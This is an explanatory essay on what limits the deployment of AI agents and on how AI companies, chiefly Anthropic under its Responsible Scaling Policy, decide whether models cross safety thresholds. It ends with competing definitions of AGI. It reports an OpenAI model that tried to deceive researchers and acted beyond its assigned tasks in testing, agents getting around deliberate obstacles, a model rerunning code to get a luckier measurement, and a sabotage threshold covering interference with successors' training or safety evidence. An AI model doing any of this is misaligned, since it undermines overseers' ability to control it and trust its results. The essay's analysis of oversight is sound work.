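Companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work, and about 93% served people rather than other software. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge, and they mostly dealt with it by limiting what the agent could do.

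These figures date from April to November 2025, so today's agents may well work for longer without help. People in the researchers' professional networks were overrepresented among the respondents. The main results cover only systems that had reached at least a pilot, so they cannot explain why other systems never got that far.

### Cost per task

If cost is the only problem, the agent settles every claim correctly but the company loses money on each one. Besides paying to run the model, the company may also have to pay someone to check its work.

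Suppose a company uses an agent to process claims. Each attempt costs $2 in computing and succeeds half the time. A clerk spends $10 worth of time checking each result and sends failures back for another attempt. On average, each correct claim takes two attempts and two checks, which cost $24. If the clerk could have settled the claim alone for $20, the agent is not worth using. Halving the price of the model lowers the cost only to $22, while raising the success rate to 80% lowers it to $15, so this company should look for a more reliable model before a cheaper one.

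This assumes that attempts are independent. The clerk would have to settle by hand any claims that the agent always gets wrong.

For highly paid work, the price of the model may hardly matter. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the cost of running a model was negligible compared with the cost of paying experts such as doctors or senior engineers, so they used the best models they could get. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models. One of the other three had so much routine maintenance that it trained an open-weight model to run on chips the company already owned.

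Costs can also be hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that the computing an agent used on GAIA varied widely between attempts at the same task. If an agent costs $2 on Monday and $100 on Tuesday for the same claim, a company will have trouble setting a budget for it.

### Enough computing power

An agent can be reliable and cheap per task but still be available to only a few people, because running many copies takes many chips. If only inference compute is missing, the insurer's agent works, but people have to wait to use it.

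To illustrate scale, again with invented figures, suppose two labs have identical models and a group of 8 chips can run 40 agents at once, or five per chip. The larger lab has 100,000 chips and the smaller has 10,000.

| | Larger lab | Smaller lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Agents running at once | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Two-hour tasks finished per day | 6 million | 600,000 |

The two models would score the same on a test, but one lab can do ten times as much work as the other. To catch up without buying more chips, the smaller lab would have to run 50 agents on each chip instead of five. It might achieve part of that increase with better software or a smaller model that performs equally well.

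Neither lab could use all of its chips to run agents, since each also needs some for training. If the larger lab kept 80% of its chips for training and experiments, it would have 20,000 left and could run 100,000 agents. For the same reason, a country's total chip count can overstate how many agents it can run.

Capacity also depends on how much computing each task needs, and achieving the highest test scores may take a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 78 times the usual token budget on Humanity's Last Exam. If the larger lab's two-hour tasks each needed 78 times as many tokens, it would finish about 77,000 a day instead of 6 million. So a lab may truthfully report a score without being able to offer that level of performance to all its customers at once.

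Many deployed agents don't need to respond quickly. Among those for which Pan and colleagues had an answer, 66% could take minutes or longer. Five of the 20 teams they interviewed needed immediate responses, including some whose agents talk to people aloud. An insurer that can process claims overnight needs fewer chips than one that must answer many customers at once.

### Existing systems and staff

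Suppose the insurer's agent has the skill to settle claims and meets every other condition. The company still cannot deploy it if the agent cannot open the claims database or no manager has the authority to approve what it does.

Even after a system is deployed successfully, switching to a model with higher scores can break it, because developers write their prompts, harnesses and tests around the behavior of a particular model. At least one team in the study by Pan and colleagues ran old models alongside new ones for this reason. Three-quarters of the teams had no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions in use, so they could not look up whether a new model was safe to switch to. Customers may therefore keep using an old model for months after a lab improves on it.

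Deployment also requires staff who can check the agent's work. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they often deployed agents inside their own organisations first, where mistakes do less damage and more people can notice them. Even the agents that served outside customers usually assisted experts, who checked the final answer. If the insurer has already dismissed the clerks who can recognise a valid claim, it has lost the people who could make an unreliable agent usable by checking its decisions.

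### Safeguards

A model can also be too dangerous to release because of what users might do with it or what it might do on its own. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model that had impressed its testers.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, mainly because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair these flaws, so Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and required them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require these restrictions.

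Mythos Preview was already good enough to use, and the partners were using it. But Anthropic lacked the safeguards to offer it to everyone, and said it was developing them for later models. So the model could be deployed to a partner securing a web browser, but not to the general public.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, though, it tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond the tasks they had given it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 28 September 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

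Persistence helps an agent finish a task when something goes wrong, but it also makes the agent more likely to get around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose, such as a password. A test that only counts finished tasks would reward both behaviors. This is a good reason to measure compliance separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do, although they did not design their metrics to catch a model that deceives its testers.

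News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont described a delay, while Gangwar described a cancellation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported only that the company had chosen not to release the model. By November, OpenAI's leading public model was GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Legal permission

A government can block a model's deployment overnight, even if the model itself hasn't changed. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, which few people outside the company were allowed to use because of fears about hacking, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its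 latest AI models offline* (2026).

The directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including those living in the United States. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality quickly enough. The company objected that the government had not said what its security concerns were, and called the matter a misunderstanding. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

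Fable 5 was as capable on 13 June as on 11 June, but anyone ranking countries by their best publicly available model would have had to remove it from the American side for almost three weeks. Although the ranking would have been correct about what customers could use, it would have been a poor guide to what American labs knew how to build.

Even a company with permission to use a model may have to pay for the model's mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages. An insurer may likewise have to honour payments that its AI agent promises to customers.

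### Using an unreleased model inside the lab

A lab can benefit from a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the system card. They could use it to write code, run experiments and look for flaws in the company's software. A lab can also use one model to produce training material for the next. Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview partly on data generated by other models.

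Most of the conditions for deployment are easier to meet inside a lab. The staff are experts who can check the model's work and change their own software to suit it. The lab doesn't need to make a profit on each task, and it has less reason to worry that a stranger will use the model to attack a hospital. Internal use also takes fewer chips. With the invented figures from before, giving 2,000 employees ten agents each would take 4,000 chips, or 4% of what the larger lab owns. A model that is far too expensive to offer to the public could therefore still be worth using inside the lab that built it.

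Internal use has its own dangers, since an agent that helps with a lab's research may have access to the lab's most valuable systems. Anthropic was worried enough about this to test Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff, which it had not done with any earlier model. The company says it later discovered problems in its safety processes through using the model. Legal restrictions can also apply inside a lab. The June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so complying only by excluding foreigners would have divided its research staff by nationality.

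It is hard to say how much a lab gains from using AI in its research. Even if a model helps every engineer write code faster, they may still have to wait for chips or for experiments to finish. Anthropic judged that faster research through AI did not explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than its predecessors. But that judgment dates from April and covers the tools that helped build Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview might help build.

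### What outsiders can tell

Outsiders can usually treat a lab's best released model as a lower bound on what the lab has. In March 2026, a careful observer could have known that Anthropic had at least Claude Opus 4.6, but would have badly underestimated the company, whose staff were already using Mythos Preview. If a rival had released a model slightly better than Opus 4.6 that month, newspapers could have reported that it had passed Anthropic. The rival would have had the better released model, but Anthropic might still have been ahead when unreleased models were included.

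An upper bound is much harder to find. A lab that announces nothing may have nothing new, or it may have a model it is still testing. Outsiders could guess from how long labs have usually taken to release a model after finishing it, but that delay can change when a safety test fails or a government intervenes.

Withholding a model is weak evidence that the model is good. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because it was so capable, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Another lab might hold back a model because it is disappointing or too expensive to run. A company can also benefit if investors believe it has a model too powerful to sell.

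It helps a great deal if people outside the company have used the model. Government organisations and other outside groups tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published benchmark results along with examples of the model's failures. Much less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. We can conclude from Jain's statement and the news reports that OpenAI had built a more persistent agent by late September and did not trust it. We can't tell from them what its success rate was on any task, what it cost to run, or whether OpenAI's own engineers kept using it after the company decided not to sell it.

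## How AI companies decide that a model has crossed a safety threshold

Outsiders can learn little about unreleased models, so they rely heavily on what companies publish under their own safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that work in much the same way. Each company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, states what level of it would be worrying, and then tests its models for it. When a model reaches that level, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters.

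Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", each with a lower alert threshold that gives the company time to prepare.

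### Above, not ruled out, and treated as above

Suppose a lorry driver comes to a bridge with a 20-tonne limit, and his scale is accurate to within 2 tonnes. A reading of 25 means the lorry is over the limit, and a reading of 15 means it is under. If the scale reads 19, he cannot rule out that the lorry is too heavy, so he may decide to take another road. He is then treating the lorry as over the limit, although nobody has shown that it is.

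When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had since October 2024 required a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer make that case about Opus 4's ability to help people with basic technical training produce weapons of mass destruction, although it had not established that the model had that ability.

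The protections include filters on dangerous biological and chemical content, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model. Eight days before activating these protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal the model.

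OpenAI's "High" designations have often been precautionary too. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same precautionary designation for hacking in February 2026. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical capability level itself. Google sped up its work on safeguards in case a later version reached that level.

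Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026, show how a company can end up unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold was again about helping people with basic technical training, this time with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic stated in advance what result it would consider notable for each test.

| Test | Notable result | Actual result |
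|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | median of at least 2 | 2 |
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | at least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Biologists write a laboratory protocol with the model's help | fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18 | 4.3 |

The model also could not reliably get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. In June it wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" the capability. By September it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have it.

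Within five months, Anthropic went from being unsure whether a model was above the threshold, to treating one as above it, to finding that one was. The last step made little practical difference, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has had much more trouble with its threshold for AI that does AI research. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Other dangerous capabilities might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

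Anthropic added its AI R&D threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher level was the ability to dramatically speed up "effective scaling", meaning the combined gains from more computing power and better algorithms.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level threshold, but said that being confident a model had not crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic took this precaution anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for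 every model clearly better than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 replaced the entry-level wording with a test of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities improving twice as fast.

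Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, addressed another difficult case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools bring it back up. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, yet the results would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the usual trend might well continue. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

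Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

- its models would be able to fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research.

For the acceleration to count, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected. That rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Finally, it must be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

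Version 3.4 was still the latest in early November 2026, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

### From a 9-fold gain to an 81-fold gain

In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, a lab ordinarily triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which requires a yearly gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. An 18-fold gain would equal only about 1.3 ordinary years of progress, because log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

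If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since one year of algorithmic progress normally gives a threefold gain, researchers would have to make three years of progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take more than tripling researchers' productivity, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace without more chips therefore takes nine times the labour. Under this model, making researchers L times as productive in Anthropic's example would speed up overall progress by a factor of ½ + ½√L.

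| Researchers' productivity | Effective gain in a year | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 9-fold | 1 |
| doubled | about 14-fold | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 81-fold | 2 |

Anthropic rejected a reading of the threshold under which a doubling of productivity would have crossed it. Under the reading it adopted, that doubling takes a lab only a fifth of the way from the ordinary pace to the required one.

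Cotra estimates that roughly four to nine times as much labour would be needed, a range that allows for uncertainty. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means each researcher working ten times as fast, which is better than having ten times as many researchers because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

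Anthropic had estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a much larger productivity boost, about 40-fold. In April its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which the company estimated had less than doubled the rate of progress. The simple model gives a 40-fold requirement if the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the 0.3 power of labour, rather than the 0.5 power Cotra uses.

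Whether a model has crossed the threshold depends heavily on this exponent. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a 12-fold productivity boost from internal models. With her exponent, that boost makes progress about 2.2 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.3, progress is only about 1.55 times as fast, well short of the threshold. Staff may also be poor judges of their own productivity, so their reports are weak evidence whichever exponent is used.

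### Ruling on the research threshold

Anthropic also tries to measure acceleration directly. It combines hundreds of benchmarks into an index, plots its best models over time, and compares the recent slope with the earlier one. With Mythos Preview, the recent slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the recent period was taken to begin. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

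It gave several reasons. People who had worked on the model said they had made the main advances without much help from AI. Some early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be exaggerated. The slope also measured past progress. This is a weakness in any threshold that depends on the pace of progress, because the evidence may arrive months after the model responsible for it. Version 3.4 partly deals with this by counting progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

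The main reason was that employees had used Mythos Preview extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. In one case, it made new errors in a technical tutorial even after its user had twice asked it to check the facts. In another, it repeatedly reran identical code to get a better measurement by chance. Of 18 employees surveyed, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months' work on its harness.

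Formal tests did not help Anthropic decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the safety threshold, because the model beat the threshold scores on nearly every task the company had once used to show that its models were far from automating research. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, made the final decision using qualitative judgment.

Anthropic decided in July that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of that report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR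 calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the figure on Anthropic's index from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

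From the same evidence, people have reached different conclusions:

- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.
- Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it.
- Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports.
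- Days later Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not trigger it, a decision that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes.

A range of 1.1 to 2.9 neither shows that progress has doubled nor rules it out, so whether the threshold is met depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the approach Anthropic adopted in 2024, the company had to show that a model was well below a threshold, and this evidence could not show that. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is.

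### Where use enters the definitions

The table of thresholds in version 3.4 has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and some of its entries depend on more than what a model can do. The weapons thresholds, however, depend only on ability, so a model that could help a novice make a weapon meets the threshold even if nobody ever asks it to.

The condition about replacing research staff depends partly on what the models cost to run. Suppose Anthropic's researchers cost $1 billion a year, an invented figure, and its models could do all their work for $6 billion. The models would not meet the condition. If cheaper chips then cut the cost to $4 billion, the same models would meet it with no change in their abilities. The condition therefore comes close to a test of whether the capability is deployable, though Anthropic would not have to replace anyone for it to be met.

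The condition about accelerating progress depends more on actual use, because even a model that is very good at research doesn't accelerate progress if nobody uses it.

The threshold for sabotage depends most on how a model is used. It covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive people. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems widely used inside AI companies, which could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. If one company uses a model to answer customers' questions and another lets it rewrite training code, the model may be above the threshold only at the second company. That company could bring the model back below the threshold by removing its access.

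Anthropic describes this threshold as similar in spirit to the old one about entry-level research, and believes it applies to several past models. A reader who knew only that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold could easily have concluded that Anthropic had no models in this category.

### Fixed lines or overall risk

A company that commits to a fixed threshold makes its decision before it has a valuable model waiting for release. Outsiders can check whether it keeps the commitment, and employees can object if it does not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would like companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing should not count, but he expects them to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

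Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons gives some support to this prediction. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. Anthropic admitted in April that, read very literally, this wording already described Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make people more productive in general. Under version 3.3, a model must instead "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise get by recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. By August, Anthropic was reporting that its models might significantly help such actors but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

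The change is defensible because a threshold that many existing models have already crossed is no use as a warning about the next model, and Anthropic had announced that it would probably revise the text. But a company that simply found the old threshold inconvenient could have done the same.

The main problem with fixed thresholds is that companies have to set them before they understand the danger. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that the level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards and used it to trigger further testing instead. It also dropped a rule requiring a fixed safety margin between a model and the threshold, because nobody knew how to calculate it with confidence.

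Assessing overall risk avoids some of these problems. The danger from a model depends on what it can do, who can use it, what it has access to and how good its safeguards are. A capable model behind strong filters may be safer than a weaker one that anybody can download and modify. For this reason, since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has published a Risk Report every three to six months that weighs capabilities and safeguards together. The company still has to say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but the answer matters less when the safeguards are already in place.

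However, an overall judgment is much harder to check, because a company can keep concluding that "the risk is low" whatever its tests show. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on each model and then decides by "vibes", and he wants the company to say what score would have triggered a threshold.

Competition is another reason for the shift. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It still makes a narrower promise: if it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk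 is contained. To apply this promise, Anthropic has to judge both whether it has reached the threshold, or soon will, and whether it is ahead of its rivals.

### Companies as their own judges

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

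Anthropic decides whether its own models have crossed the automated-research threshold, and that decision also affects how much outside scrutiny the company must accept. It has to commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past that threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Even entirely honest decision-makers therefore have a reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, because the opposite conclusion brings extra work and possibly a delay.

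There are some checks on Anthropic's decisions. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, staff can report violations anonymously, and the trust can demand an external review, although The Next Web reports that it had not done so. Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require. One of them, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic still chose METR again, which suggests that it wanted more than praise.

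Outside reviewers still depend on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used Anthropic's own internal report as its only evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more evidence for its study of acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if the evidence shows how to make AI research go faster, but the redactions prevent the public from checking either Anthropic's ruling or METR's doubts about it.

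## Milestones such as AGI: defined by ability or by use

Anthropic and its critics are arguing about one written threshold for automated research, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many. The term roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, rather than at one kind such as chess. Some definitions are based on what a system can do, and others on how much money it makes or how much human work it replaces. Two labs using different definitions could therefore each correctly claim to be first to AGI, years apart.

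*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions. It treats AGI as a family of related concepts.

### Judging potential

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, compares nine definitions of AGI and proposes six criteria for a good one. The fourth is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this criterion, a system that has shown it can do the required tasks at the required level is AGI, even if nobody outside the lab ever uses it. A definition can therefore require that AI be capable of replacing a certain share of workers, but not that it has already replaced them.

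They reason that deployment depends on non-technical factors such as laws, social attitudes and worries about safety. If the definition required public use, an order like the American export controls of June 2026 could mean that a lab's system stopped counting as AGI overnight, even if its abilities hadn't changed.

Showing "potential" takes more than a single success, though. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of subjects. Morris and colleagues replied that a model does not yet perform well enough if its code or mathematics is not reliably correct.

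"Levels of AGI" rates systems on generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) and performance (how well it does them). An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median adult who has the relevant skill, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of those adults. "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" are the levels above that. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and physical tasks don't count. ChatGPT in September 2023 was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so it counted as "Emerging AGI".

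When AGI arrives on this scale depends on which definition is used. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging level. They think that Competent best matches many older definitions and that OpenAI's definition is closer to Exceptional. The race to AGI may therefore have ended by 2023, or it may not end until a system reaches the Competent or Exceptional level.

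It is also hard to tell when a model reaches a level, because that would take a standard set of tasks covering most of what people do with their minds. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which says that a lack of empirical grounding still leads people to overestimate some AI tools and underestimate others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes another framework, which scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. This unevenness is a problem for any definition that requires "most" tasks. A model could pass most of them and still be unable to do a job, since nearly every job requires remembering things from one week to the next.

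### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This falls somewhere between a definition by ability and a definition by use. "Outperform" is about ability, which a lab could test in private. But whether work is economically valuable depends on what people will pay for.

Morris and colleagues object that OpenAI's charter seems to require that a system be deployed before it counts as AGI, because otherwise it produces no economic value. The charter can also be read as requiring only the ability to do economically valuable work, which one could test on a list of the work people are paid for today, without selling anything. OpenAI does not specify in the charter which it meant.

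OpenAI's definition also leaves "most" undefined. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers who earn $40,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each. Office workers hold 40% of the jobs but earn 60% of the wages. A system that outperformed every office worker but no manual worker would count as AGI if "most" is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by jobs. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021.

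### A definition in dollars

A vague definition of AGI does little harm in a mission statement, but OpenAI also signed a contract that depended on the term. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

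In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system would also have had to pass a test much like the charter's.

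Read literally, even the profit test is about ability, because a system could be able to generate $100 billion before it had earned anything. But OpenAI would probably have had to earn most of the money to prove that. Profit also depends on competitors, the price of chips and the quality of the sales team. If two labs had identical models but one had ten times as many customers, that lab might be the only one to pass. Many companies have also made $100 billion from products that are not intelligent.

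A profit test is attractive because accountants can check whether it has been met, which they can't do for "most economically valuable work". The test also suited Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Microsoft could therefore expect to keep its rights for years, however capable the models became.

In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified one or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032, with or without AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had not published a clear definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or the names of its members.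 The panel may have had to apply the old definition, since the companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition had not changed.

The clause seems to have ended two months later. Microsoft announced that, under an amended agreement, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause is dead.

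### Why two forecasts differ by 69 years

People who forecast AGI must also choose whether to define it by ability or by use. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything.

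One group of respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The instructions for both questions were to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

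| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast puts full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than 60 years. These answers are very odd. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Full automation looks even easier as worded, since the wording requires only that the machines could be built.

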